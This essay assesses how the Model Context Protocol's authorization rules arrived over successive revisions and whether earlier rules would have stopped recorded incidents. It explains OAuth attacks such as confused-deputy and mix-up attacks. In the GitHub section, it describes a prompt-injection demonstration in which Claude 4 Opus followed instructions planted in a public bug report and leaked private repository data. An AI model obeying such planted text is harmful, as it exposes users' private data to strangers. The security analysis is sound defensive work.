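Kenton Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, has gone further and argued that authorization is MCP's big advantage over OpenAPI, an older standard format for describing what a web service can do and how to call it. Willison (2025) quoted him on 8 November 2025 as saying that "it is very clear about auth".

Varda granted that an agent could read a service's documentation and write its own login code. But then the agent would hold the access token, and a prompt injection might cause it to give the token away. Under MCP, the software around the model can handle the token without ever showing it to the model. Varda also credited MCP with bringing Dynamic Client Registration into use, since "practically nobody" had implemented it before, and thought this might be the most important thing in the specification.

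Varda is right that the method was rare. A reviewer of k6l3's proposal had also listed as a disadvantage that few authorization servers seemed to support it. But Varda overstates it when he says that MCP "requires" the method, since the draft merged in January 2025 only recommended it. The maintainers have since changed their minds and now prefer that clients identify themselves with Client ID Metadata Documents, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap.

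The larger limitation is that Varda was describing MCP a year after launch, when its authorization rules had already gone through two versions. In November 2024 the comparison would have favored OpenAPI, which already had a vocabulary for describing a service's login requirements, while MCP had nothing. A participant in the *Authentication* discussion suggested borrowing from it. Varda makes a good case that the eventual design was worth having, but this doesn't settle whether users had to wait for it.

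### Where the two sides part

Critics and defenders disagree on four questions.

1. **Was remote use foreseeable?** Soria Parra says that the team anticipated it, and the launch specification included an HTTP transport, so little of the factual dispute remains. The live disagreement is over what followed from it. Critics think that a remote transport should not have gone out without a login, while defenders think that a protocol used mainly on single machines could wait for one.

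2. **Would earlier rules have prevented real harm?** If attackers mostly exploited servers that accepted requests from anyone, the missing login was costly. If they mostly used malicious packages, careless code or hostile text, a login at launch would have changed little.

3. **Were usable standards ready?** OAuth was well established in 2024, and reviewers proposed sensible ways to use it within weeks. Defenders reply that it did not fit a system in which clients and servers meet as strangers, and that the extension designed for this had hardly any users.

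4. **Which risks are a protocol's job?** Critics want safe behavior built into the rules. Soria Parra assigns much of the danger to models, hosts and the people who choose which servers to install. A fair judgment needs a separate answer for each risk, because a protocol can require a token far more easily than it can make a model ignore a malicious sentence.

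## MCP's protections in the order they arrived

MCP has had five revisions, including the one at launch, and their changelogs give exact dates for most of its protections. The four later revisions came out 121, 205, 365 and 610 days after the public launch on 25 November 2024. Some of their protections fill gaps that existed from the start, but others fix weaknesses introduced by the first login framework, so counting from launch can overstate how long a weakness existed.

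### At launch: a warning about HTTP servers

The launch revision of the Model Context Protocol is dated 5 November 2024, twenty days before Anthropic released the protocol. Its page on transports set three rules for HTTP servers. A server had to check the Origin header on every incoming connection. If it ran on the user's own machine, it should accept connections only from that machine. Servers should also "implement proper authentication for all connections", though the specification included no login framework or other standard way to do so.

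The Origin rule defends against DNS rebinding, an attack that can occur when someone visits a hostile web page while an MCP server is running on the same computer. The page's owner points the page's domain name to the visitor's machine, and scripts on the page can then send requests to the local server. The browser includes an Origin header in each request that identifies the site the script came from, so a server that checks the header can refuse these requests.

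HTTP servers therefore had one mandatory defense from the start. It doesn't stop a stranger from calling a remote server directly, because a program that isn't a browser can send any Origin header, or none.

### Day 121: the first login framework

The 26 March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave remote servers a standard way to require a login. A server that requires a login answers the client's first request with the HTTP code 401, "unauthorized". Under the March rules, the client then looked for a description of the login service at the root of the MCP server's domain. If it found none, it tried three default paths, one each for approving access, collecting a token and registering.

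The framework included ordinary OAuth safeguards. Clients had to send tokens in a request header and never in a web address, where they could end up in server logs. They also had to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the short-lived code that the browser carries back after a login. The client creates a secret and sends a scrambled version of it with the login request. It sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

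The March rules required servers to check that a token was valid, but did not explicitly require them to check that it had been issued for that server. They also allowed an MCP server to give access to another company's service and rely on that company's login, and recommended that unknown clients register themselves automatically. Both choices made it easier to connect clients and servers, and both needed further rules in June.

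The other protection in the Model Context Protocol's March changelog was tool annotations. A host can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, but a malicious server can mislabel its tools.

### Parecki's correction

On 3 April 2025, eight days after the framework came out, *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) proposed a fairly small repair. Parecki is director of identity standards at Okta, which sells login services. Developers had been complaining that every MCP server now had to issue tokens as well as serve data. Parecki pointed out that OAuth has always treated these as separate roles, which one program or two unrelated services can fill.

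The March text mentioned that the authorization server could be a separate service. But it also had clients look for that server at the MCP server's own address, and Parecki saw this discovery rule as the main reason the MCP server had to fill both roles. He suggested replacing it with Protected Resource Metadata, a short document in which a server names the authorization server it trusts. The client reads the document and logs in at that authorization server as usual. A company can then use a login product it already has, and the MCP server only has to check tokens.

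Parecki used PayPal to show how little a company might have to build. PayPal's new MCP server had its own addresses for approving access and issuing tokens, but it sent users straight to PayPal's normal login page. He also argued that a token for an MCP server shouldn't work on the same company's ordinary programming interface, which was an early argument for tying each token to one destination.

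Four days after Parecki's post, Delimarsky, writing as localden (2025), in *[RFC] Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, opened a pull request to make the MCP server a resource server that relies on an outside login service. The maintainers published a revised draft in late April, according to den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification*. At about the same time, Protected Resource Metadata became an official internet standard, RFC 9728. The final version of the specification came out on 18 June, and Parecki confirmed that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins themselves.

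From Parecki's post to the published revision took 76 days, which is quick for a standard with this many contributors.

### Day 205: tokens that work at one server

The June revision also required clients to use resource indicators. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, has a good example of how a malicious server might obtain one.

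Someone looking for a server to manage travel plans finds a blog post that recommends one. In the address it gives, a capital I replaces the "l" in "travel". The two letters look nearly identical, so the user pastes the address into an MCP client without noticing. Without resource indicators, the attack goes as follows:

1. The client contacts the fake server, which returns a copy of the real server's metadata document. The copy names the real authorization server and the real permissions.
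2. The client opens the real authorization server's login page. The user sees nothing wrong, because the page is genuine.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token that doesn't specify a destination.
4. The client sends the token to the fake server, which uses it to read the user's data on the real one.

With resource indicators, the client adds the address of the server it is connected to when it asks for the token. It works this out for itself, so the fake server can't substitute the real address. The attack then fails in one of two places:

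1. The authorization server can show the address to the user or refuse to issue a token for a server it doesn't recognize.
2. If the user approves anyway, the authorization server marks the token as valid only for the fake server. When the fake server presents it to the real one, the real server sees that the token is for someone else and rejects it.

In this version of the attack, the fake server copies a metadata document that the June revision introduced. The March framework didn't tie tokens to a server either, so resource indicators fixed an older gap as well as a weakness in the new design, which reviewers spotted while the design was still a draft.

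The protection also depends on the authorization server supporting the field. In June 2025 den.dev called it "best-effort", because an authorization server without that support would ignore the field and issue a token anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still describes the benefit as depending on that support. A real server must reject tokens that it can't confirm were issued for it, but if the authorization server gives every token the same general label, a stolen token may pass the check.

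A client can't easily tell when an authorization server has ignored its request. In December 2025, *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2025) proposed a remedy for OAuth as a whole. The authorization server would state in its reply which resource the token is valid for, and the client could compare that with the resource it requested.

### Day 205: token passthrough and the confused deputy

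Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an existing service, such as an accounting system. The easiest way to build one is to forward the client's token to that service without checking it. The June rules of the Model Context Protocol forbid this practice, called token passthrough. An MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it, and it needs a separate token to call the service behind it.

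The Model Context Protocol guide to security best practices explains the ban. If the MCP server passes tokens along, it can't tell its clients apart, and the accounting system's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source. Someone holding a stolen accounting token could use the MCP server to extract data. Controls that depend on knowing the caller, such as request limits, may also stop working.

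The confused deputy problem is harder to see. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. Here the deputy is an MCP proxy server, which connects many MCP clients to another company's service but identifies itself to that company with a single fixed client ID. The attack works like this:

1. A user logs in through the proxy and approves its access to the other company's service. That company's login page stores a cookie in the browser, recording that the user has approved this client ID.
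2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy automatically and gives the attacker's own address as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The user clicks it. The other company recognizes the proxy's client ID, finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The proxy sends its authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the service as the user.

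The user's only mistake was clicking a link, and they never saw an approval page for the attacker's client. The attack needs four conditions: a fixed client ID, automatic registration, a cookie that remembers consent, and a proxy that doesn't itself ask the user for approval. The March framework had made this combination likely by recommending automatic registration and allowing this sort of proxy. The June rules removed the fourth condition by requiring the proxy to get the user's consent for each automatically registered client before sending the user on to the other company.

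The guide to best practices dates from June 2025, when the Model Context Protocol changelog listed it as a "new" page. Mirrors of the documentation also show it under older revisions, which can make the advice look older than it is. The November 2025 changelog records an update to the guide, and the current page discusses the identifiers that servers use now that the July 2026 revision has removed sessions. A warning on the page today may therefore not have been there in June 2025.

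### Day 365: recognizing the client and asking for less

On 25 November 2025, exactly a year after launch, the maintainers made Client ID Metadata Documents the recommended way for a client to identify itself to an authorization server it has no prior relationship with. The previous recommendation, in place since March, was Dynamic Client Registration.

DCR lets anyone register any client, and each request adds a record to the authorization server's database, so an attacker can flood the database. The Model Context Protocol blog noted that an administrator might find hundreds or thousands of records for one application, because each copy typically registers separately. Parecki had warned in April that automatic registration also provides no way to trace a client back to its developer. In the same post, he suggested using a web address as the client's identifier, as the social network Bluesky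 already did.

The Model Context Protocol's November rules require a client's web page to list the client's name and the addresses where an authorization server may send codes. The server checks that the client ID on the page matches the page's own address, and refuses to send a code to any address not on the list. Anyone can copy the ID, but they can't change the list without controlling the page.

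This works less well for desktop applications, which usually receive codes at "localhost", the user's own machine. Another program on the same machine can copy the ID and wait for the code there. According to the specification, CIMD can't prevent this by itself, and authorization servers must show users the name of the host that will receive the code.

The method also creates a new risk, because the authorization server now fetches a web address supplied by a stranger. In an attack called server-side request forgery, that address could point to an internal administration page that only the authorization server can reach. The specification advises authorization servers to guard against this.

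The second change lets a client request permissions as it needs them. For example, a client can begin with permission to read files. If the user later asks the assistant to edit one, the server replies with an error that names the missing permission, and the client asks the user to approve it. A stolen token opens only what the user has approved so far. The benefit depends on the server's developer, because if the server doesn't state which permissions an operation needs, the client requests every permission in the server's published list.

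The November text also made PKCE stricter, which the changelog doesn't list separately. A client must now confirm that the authorization server supports PKCE and stop the login if the server doesn't advertise it.

The rule on Origin headers is the smallest change in this group. MCP's November rules require servers to answer an invalid Origin header with HTTP 403 ("Forbidden"). Servers have had to check the header since launch, so the new rule only specifies the reply.

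### Day 610: checking who issued the code

Anthropic called the revision of 28 July 2026 the fifth spec release. Its main authorization change is the issuer check, which defends against mix-up attacks. In these attacks, a malicious authorization server obtains a code that a legitimate server issued.

Lauber (2026) proposed the check on 25 March 2026 in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. The maintainers agreed that MCP is more exposed to mix-ups than most software, because one client connects to many servers, each of which may use a different login service.

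Suppose a user's assistant is already connected to an employer's document server, which uses the employer's authorization server. The user adds a second MCP server without knowing that an attacker runs both it and its authorization server. Without the issuer check, the attack could proceed as follows:

1. The client starts a login for the new server and opens the attacker's authorization server in the browser.
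2. The attacker's authorization server redirects the browser to the employer's, with a request in the client's name for access to the employer's documents.
3. The user sees the employer's genuine login page and approves.
4. The employer's authorization server returns a code to the client. Nothing in the reply shows who issued it.
5. The client assumes that the code came from the attacker's authorization server, where the login began, and sends it there to exchange for a token.
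6. The attacker exchanges the code with the employer's authorization server and receives a token for the documents.

The earlier protections don't prevent this. PKCE fails because the client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. Resource indicators fail because the attacker writes the request in step 2 and can name the document server in it.

With the issuer check, the client records the identifier of the attacker's authorization server before it opens the browser. The employer's authorization server adds its identifier to the reply in step 4. The client sees that the two differ and abandons the login without sending the code. The attacker can't claim the employer's identifier, because clients must also confirm that an authorization server's identifier matches the address where they found its details.

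OAuth's other standard defense against mix-ups is to have each authorization server reply to a different address at the client. Lauber explained that CIMD rules this out because the client's published document is fixed and can't list an address for every authorization server the client might use. CIMD, the improvement the maintainers recommended in November 2025, therefore closed off one of the two defenses eight months before they required the other.

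The check is also weaker than some announcements suggest. The maintainers wrote in the MCP release post that clients "must validate" the issuer before redeeming a code. Under the July 2026 specification, the client must compare the issuer only when the reply contains one. If the issuer is missing, the client must reject the reply when the authorization server has advertised that it sends one. Otherwise, the client proceeds.

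That last case matters for the example because the client believes it is dealing with the attacker's authorization server, so the attacker decides what to advertise and would presumably advertise nothing. The user is protected only if the employer's authorization server includes its identifier, which the specification recommends but doesn't require.

### Day 610: the other July changes

A related rule binds a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. An MCP server can change which authorization server it uses, and a client that sent its old credentials to the new one might give them to an attacker. MCP now requires clients to store credentials separately for each issuer and to register again when the authorization server changes.

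The maintainers presented these two rules among six proposals to harden authorization, but the other four mainly help software work together. One requires a client that uses DCR to state whether it is a web or a native application, because authorization servers often assumed it was a web application and then rejected logins from desktop programs. In an article on the release candidate, Duende Software (2026) thought this would also improve the checks on where codes may be sent, but added that DCR has many problems that CIMD mitigates. The other three proposals cover how to request long-lasting access, how to combine old permissions with new ones, and where to find a server's login details.

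In the same revision the maintainers formally deprecated DCR, meaning that developers shouldn't use it in new software. It remains available for authorization servers that don't support CIMD, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Deprecation therefore doesn't close the open registration endpoints, though it may make them rarer.

MCP also stopped servers from interrupting users unprompted. Since June 2025, it has let a server ask the user for information (elicitation). Under the old rules, a server could in principle do this while the user was doing something unrelated, with little indication of why it wanted the information. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) allows such requests only while the server is handling a request from the client. A scan of GitHub for that proposal found one project that broke the new rule,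 and it belonged to the proposal's own author. The rule therefore probably required few projects to change, but it probably didn't stop much actual abuse either, and a malicious server can still ask for a password during an ordinary tool call.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the protocol, became stable shortly before the July revision. Normally each employee approves each MCP server separately, and the employer may not know which servers employees have connected. With the extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an employer sets the rules once in the system that already manages its logins. This gives the employer more control, but only when the client, the server and the login system all support the extension.

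The last change applies to the people who write the rules. Since July, a proposal for a new technical rule can't become final until the official test suite includes a matching test (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers also use this suite to score the official SDKs, so the requirement should reveal when an SDK ignores a rule. The suite doesn't test servers already deployed.

### Whether OAuth is now mandatory

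Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 revision, so even a remote MCP server with no login at all can comply with it.

The authorization pages contain dozens of rules with the word "must", including that authorization servers must implement OAuth 2.1 and that clients must send resource indicators. But the opening section applies these rules only to implementations that support authorization, so readers who skip it can easily conclude that OAuth is compulsory. Muliarchuk already made this mistake about the first version, writing wrongly in *What Changed in MCP Spec 2025-03-26?* that it "mandates OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for remote servers".

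### How long each hole was open

The table's second column gives the days from the public launch to each revision. The last column gives the days the weakness had existed by then, counted from the revision that created it. For weaknesses in OAuth logins, the count starts with the March 2025 framework, because there were no standard logins before then.

| Revision | Days since launch | Protection | Weakness it addresses | Force of the rule | Days the weakness had existed |
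|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 121 | OAuth 2.1 framework | No standard way to check callers | Optional; recommended for HTTP | 121 |
| March 2025 | 121 | Tool annotations | Hosts can't distinguish reading from deleting | Optional | 121 |
| June 2025 | 205 | Separate resource server role | Developers have to build their own login service | Required* | 84 |
| June 2025 | 205 | Resource indicators | A fake server can obtain a usable token | Required of clients* | 84 |
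| June 2025 | 205 | Ban on token passthrough | Servers forward tokens that they haven't checked | Required* | 84 |
| June 2025 | 205 | Consent for each client of a proxy | Confused deputy | Required* | 84 |
| June 2025 | 205 | Security best practices page | Scattered advice | Mostly guidance | 205 |
| November 2025 | 365 | CIMD | Open registration with no link to a developer | Recommended* | 244 |
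| November 2025 | 365 | Permissions in steps | Tokens that allow too much | Recommended* | 244 |
| November 2025 | 365 | 403 reply to invalid Origin headers | DNS rebinding | Required | None: servers had to check from launch |
| July 2026 | 610 | Issuer check | Authorization-server mix-up | Required of clients if an issuer is present* | 489 |
| July 2026 | 610 | Credentials bound to issuer | Credentials sent to the wrong authorization server | Required* | 489 |
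| July 2026 | 610 | DCR deprecated | Open registration | Old method still allowed | Not yet closed |
| July 2026 | 610 | Prompts only during a client's request | Unexpected requests to the user for information | Required | 405 |
| July 2026 | 610 | Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Employers can't control connections centrally | Optional extension | Just under 489 |
| July 2026 | 610 | Tests before a proposal is final | Untested rules | Required of proposals | Not applicable |

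*Applies only to implementations that support authorization.

Every protection after the first framework was late if MCP's wide adoption began in spring 2025, but only the July 2026 changes were late if it began in spring 2026.

The last column supports both sides. Most of the later protections fix logins, and a protocol without logins didn't need them, so it would be unfair to count the issuer check as missing for all 610 days. But the maintainers wrote the March 2025 framework themselves, and most of its holes were familiar. Tabata (2026) observed in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that the July changes introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts and that OAuth practitioners had recognized all of them for many years.

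Experience with MCP may explain why mix-ups became a higher priority, since Lauber described them as a growing risk as deployments came to involve more login services. It doesn't explain as well why the first framework lacked a check that the OAuth community had standardized in 2022, since that framework was already meant to let one client connect to many unfamiliar servers.

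## Recorded incidents and whether earlier rules would have stopped them

If MCP's protections came too late, there should be cases of harm that they would have prevented. By early December 2026, enough incidents had been recorded to check. The test for each is whether a later rule would have stopped it if the rule had been in force and the developer had followed it. It also matters whether anyone lost anything, because several of the best-known incidents are demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts.

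### Servers with no login

On Friday 20 March 2026, the security company UpGuard found an MCP server that let anyone on the internet read a private equity firm's database. Pollock (2026), in *Shared Context*, counted 8,385 tables, which held 21,620 current contacts, employees' emails, deal terms and administrator credentials for services such as AWS and Cloudflare. UpGuard alerted the firm, and the data became inaccessible the following Monday. The firm never replied, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone else had read the data.

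Critics had warned of exactly this, but MCP had introduced a standard way to require a login almost a year before the exposure. The firm didn't use it. No rule required it to, and none does now. A rule making logins compulsory would have prevented the exposure if the firm had followed it. The case is stronger evidence that authorization should have been mandatory than that it was added too late.

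A missing login also contributed to a break-in at Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes for other companies. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data*, the attacker got in on 26 October 2026 through a test installation of Grafana, a monitoring dashboard, that still had its default administrator password. From there the attacker reached an internal MCP server that had no login and held full administrative rights over the development systems. Three days later the attacker had access to parts of the production systems. Chainstack said customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords) may have leaked.

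A login on the MCP server would have removed one step from this attack, but not the default password that started it. The server's excessive rights were at least as serious a mistake. MCP's November 2025 rules on requesting permissions in steps wouldn't have helped with that, because they govern what a user grants to a client, while the company decides how much power to give its own server.

Large software makers have left out authentication too. *MCP Incidents*, a running list by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for AI agents, includes two flaws from spring 2026 in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, both involving missing authentication. Microsoft staff had helped write MCP's authorization rules.

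### A rule that an official tool didn't follow

The MCP Inspector is the official tool developers run on their own machines to test MCP servers. It consists of a browser page and a proxy that passes the page's requests to the server under test. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) reported for the company Oligo that the proxy didn't check where requests came from. If a developer visited a malicious website while the Inspector was running, the site could make the proxy run commands on the developer's machine.

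The flaw, listed in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, classes it as missing authentication. Tenable, another security company that says it discovered the flaw, said the tool was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Lumelsky demonstrated the attack and found copies of the Inspector exposed to the internet, but reported no victims.

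No later rule was needed here. The launch specification already required HTTP servers to check the Origin header and recommended that they authenticate every connection. Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector fixed the flaw with both measures, adding an Origin check and a secret token for each session. The danger is the one the rule describes, though someone could argue that a testing proxy isn't an MCP server in the specification's sense.

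The fix was also slow. Anthropic told Oligo that another researcher had reported the flaw on 26 March 2025, the day the first authorization framework came out. Oligo's article about the fix is dated 27 June.

OSV's *CVE-2026-55837*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a later case of the same mistake in a local helper program in the MCP server of the data company dbt. The program accepted requests without checking which host they were addressed to, so a malicious web page could use DNS rebinding to steal the user's access tokens.

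### Faults in the login code

Adding a login adds code, which can have its own flaws. The clearest example is mcp-remote, a small program that lets a host that supports only local servers connect to remote ones. On 9 July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) described a flaw in the program with a severity score of 9.6.

The fault lay in how mcp-remote handled authorization data. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 took a login-page address from the remote server and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, without properly checking it first. A malicious server could therefore send text that the user's computer would run as a command. JFrog achieved full control of the command on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux.

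JFrog demonstrated the flaw on its own machines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database. CISA made that assessment on the day JFrog published, so it doesn't rule out later attacks.

MCP's later protections wouldn't have stopped this attack, because resource indicators and issuer checks apply to tokens and authorization codes, and the attack succeeds before the user sees a login page. Earlier rules wouldn't have helped either. If MCP had launched with OAuth, clients would have started opening addresses supplied by unknown parties four months sooner.

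Timing did matter indirectly. JFrog explains that mcp-remote became popular because remote servers appeared while most hosts could still connect only to local ones. By July 2025, the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, and Claude Desktop for paying users, could connect to remote servers directly. If hosts had gained remote connections and logins at the same time, fewer people would have needed a go-between like mcp-remote.

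The official SDKs have had similar problems. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that malicious servers could redirect a login and steal credentials from clients built with the Python kit. (The Hacker News is a security news site, unrelated to the discussion forum Hacker News.)

A flaw in the TypeScript SDK is more relevant to the question of timing. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reviews five security notices that the project published on 20 October 2026. According to one, servers built with the SDK accepted tokens issued for a different service. MCP had required servers to reject such tokens since June 2025, so for sixteen months developers could use the official SDK and break the rule without realizing it. To fix the flaw, developers must change a setting as well as update the SDK.

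The nginx-ui case is more serious, because PolicyLayer marks it as exploited in the wild. The developers of nginx-ui, a browser-based tool for managing web servers, added an MCP server with two web addresses but forgot to require a login at one of them. MCP's original HTTP design also used two addresses, and the maintainers replaced it in March 2025 with a design that uses one. nginx-ui appears to have followed the old design. If so, the new one would have made the mistake less likely, although its purpose wasn't security.

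### Data that reached the wrong customer

Asana, which makes project-management software, opened its MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found that a bug could have shown one organization's data to MCP users in another. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana stated that the exposure did not result from a hack. Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organization's data.

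Asana took the server offline, and it stayed down until 17 June. In status updates reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the interruption as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. Lyons reported for The Register that Asana gave no details of the coding error and didn't say how many customers it affected.

The MCP revision that came out on 18 June would probably not have prevented the Asana incident. Its main rules stop a token for one server from working at another, but Asana's users were all logged in to the same server, and the separation between customers inside that server failed. Nobody outside Asana can be certain without a technical account from the company.

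This kind of fault can come from ordinary mistakes in serving several clients at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records that the official TypeScript SDK could send one client's data to another if a developer reused one server object for both. The October 2026 notices that Cornelißen described include another flaw with the same effect, in a newer package. A stdio server doesn't have this problem because it has only one client. Anthropic could have foreseen the risk when it promised remote servers, but the remedy is careful code and testing rather than a login rule.

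The most damaging attack through an MCP server in 2026 was on Mittwald, a German web host. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026). The company's timeline, as given in *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026), shows that the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and then set up accounts like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Cornelißen adds that the attacker read session tokens, which keep users logged in, and that a second attack followed on the night before 12 November.

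Requiring a login alone would not have kept the attacker out, because Mittwald let the attacker open accounts. Martin wrote on 9 November that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the MCP libraries. The first test came one day after the project published the TypeScript notices. The attacker may have used one of the flaws described in those notices, but the timing doesn't show that.

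### Hostile text and a broad permission

Every login worked as intended in the GitHub demonstration. GitHub is a website where developers store code in public or private projects called repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a test with an account that had both kinds. The researchers posted a bug report containing instructions for an AI model in the public repository, which any stranger could have done. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open reports.

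The model followed the planted instructions, reading the private repositories and publishing what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked details included the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America, but nobody outside the test lost anything.

Invariant Labs stressed that the fault was not in GitHub's server code and that GitHub couldn't fix it alone. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called the combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The launch specification already required hosts to ask the user before every tool call, which might have stopped the attack. Claude Desktop asked by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

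The November 2025 rules on permissions come closest, among the later protections, to stopping this incident. If the user had initially approved access only to public repositories, the attempt to read a private one could have triggered a new approval request. But a developer who had already used the assistant on private code would not have seen this request.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce this limit. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would catch a leaked credential but presumably not a salary.

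### Malicious servers

The clearest theft of 2025 involved postmark-mcp, a program that let an AI assistant use Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. Someone outside Postmark had copied the code of the company's own MCP server and published it on npm under the same name. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 secretly sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

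Koi estimated that the attacker was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, each at a separate organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admitted that this was guesswork, and the weekly download figure looks too high, because Paubox put total downloads at 1,643 before the program disappeared from npm.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the program's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. That left little time for the 15 harmless versions to earn developers' trust, as Koi suggested they had.

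None of MCP's later rules would have stopped this. Users installed the program themselves and trusted it with their email, so checking the caller's identity would have made no difference. Approval prompts wouldn't have helped much either, because the program added the extra address after the assistant made its request. A user who checked the recipient and the text would have seen nothing wrong.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found an even more direct version of the trick in late 2026. Two fake servers on GitHub were advertised as letting an assistant check a user's points at the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) notes that the malware started before the assistant made its first tool call, so the host had no call to show the user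 for approval. Part of the malware tampered with the clipboard, where people often copy payment addresses. The thieves' wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but the same operation had 36 live repositories, so some of that money may not have come through the MCP servers.

Package verification and the lists of approved servers that Soria Parra recommended could reduce this risk. MCP's authorization framework could not replace these measures, no matter when it was introduced.

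### The cases sorted by cause

| Case | Date | Result | Main cause | Would a later MCP rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity firm | March 2026 | Data exposed | Missing protocol rule: login optional | No; a compulsory login would have, if followed |
| Chainstack | October 2026 | Break-in; customer data possibly exposed | Over-broad permission, default password, no login | No; a compulsory login would have blocked one step |
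| MCP Inspector | Published June 2025 | Demonstration | Coding error: no check on requests | Not needed; a launch rule covered the danger |
| mcp-remote | July 2025 | Demonstration | Coding error in handling login data | No |
| nginx-ui | March 2026 | Exploited, according to PolicyLayer | Coding error: one address without a login | Possibly, through the single-address design |
| Asana | May–June 2025 | Data possibly exposed | Coding error | Probably not |
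| Mittwald | October–November 2026 | 56 customer projects compromised | Unknown; probably a coding error | Probably not |
| GitHub MCP server | May 2025 | Demonstration | Prompt injection, with an over-broad permission | Possibly, through permissions in steps |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Emails stolen | Supply chain | No |
| Fake cryptocurrency servers | Reported November 2026 | Money stolen | Supply chain | No |

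None of the rules added to MCP after launch would clearly have prevented any of these ten cases, which weakens the claim that adding them late caused the harm. The two cases that best fit the critics' complaint involved servers with no login, and both happened long after a login framework existed.

The table can't show what happened in MCP's first four months, when there was no framework, because nearly all its cases are later. Few people were looking for attacks then, and most servers were local. None of the ten cases is known to have involved a confused deputy, a mix-up between authorization servers or a token obtained by a fake server. The later OAuth rules may have arrived before attackers tried these methods, or such attacks may have gone unnoticed.

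### What counts of MCP vulnerabilities measure

Published incident counts are more alarming, but they vary widely by source. The auditing firm Zealynx lists 16 incidents from April 2025 to April 2026, four of them between January and April 2026. PolicyLayer lists 13 for the same four months.

Zealynx mentions "at least 14 CVEs", but its table contains 22, nine of which come from a single disclosure by OX Security in April 2026. The firm says it excludes demonstrations without production impact, yet it includes the GitHub test and the mcp-remote flaw. For five of the 16 entries, including the Asana and postmark-mcp cases, it cites a timeline by AuthZed rather than a report from whoever found the problem or from the affected company.

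PolicyLayer's full list has 24 entries, all but one from January to June 2026. It leaves out the Asana, mcp-remote and postmark-mcp cases of 2025, so the dates are weak evidence that MCP suddenly became dangerous in 2026. The list also gives the Inspector's CVE number to an entry about OX Security's report of April 2026, and another entry describes an attack from an academic paper. PolicyLayer marks only two of the 24 as exploited in the wild, the nginx-ui flaw and one in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI models.

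Publicity alone can get a flaw recorded as an incident. OECD's *AI Agent Security Breach via MCP Protocol Exploited in CVE-2025-6514* (2026), an entry in an automated database of AI incidents, classified the mcp-remote flaw as an incident in January 2026, when the flaw was six months old. The entry was based on an article announcing a seminar.

The number of flaws found also depends on how many people look for them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that one researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, found the same coding error, which allowed server-side request forgery, in the MCP servers of five organizations. All five fixed it, so his search made users safer, but it would also add five flaws to a tally that counted each server separately.

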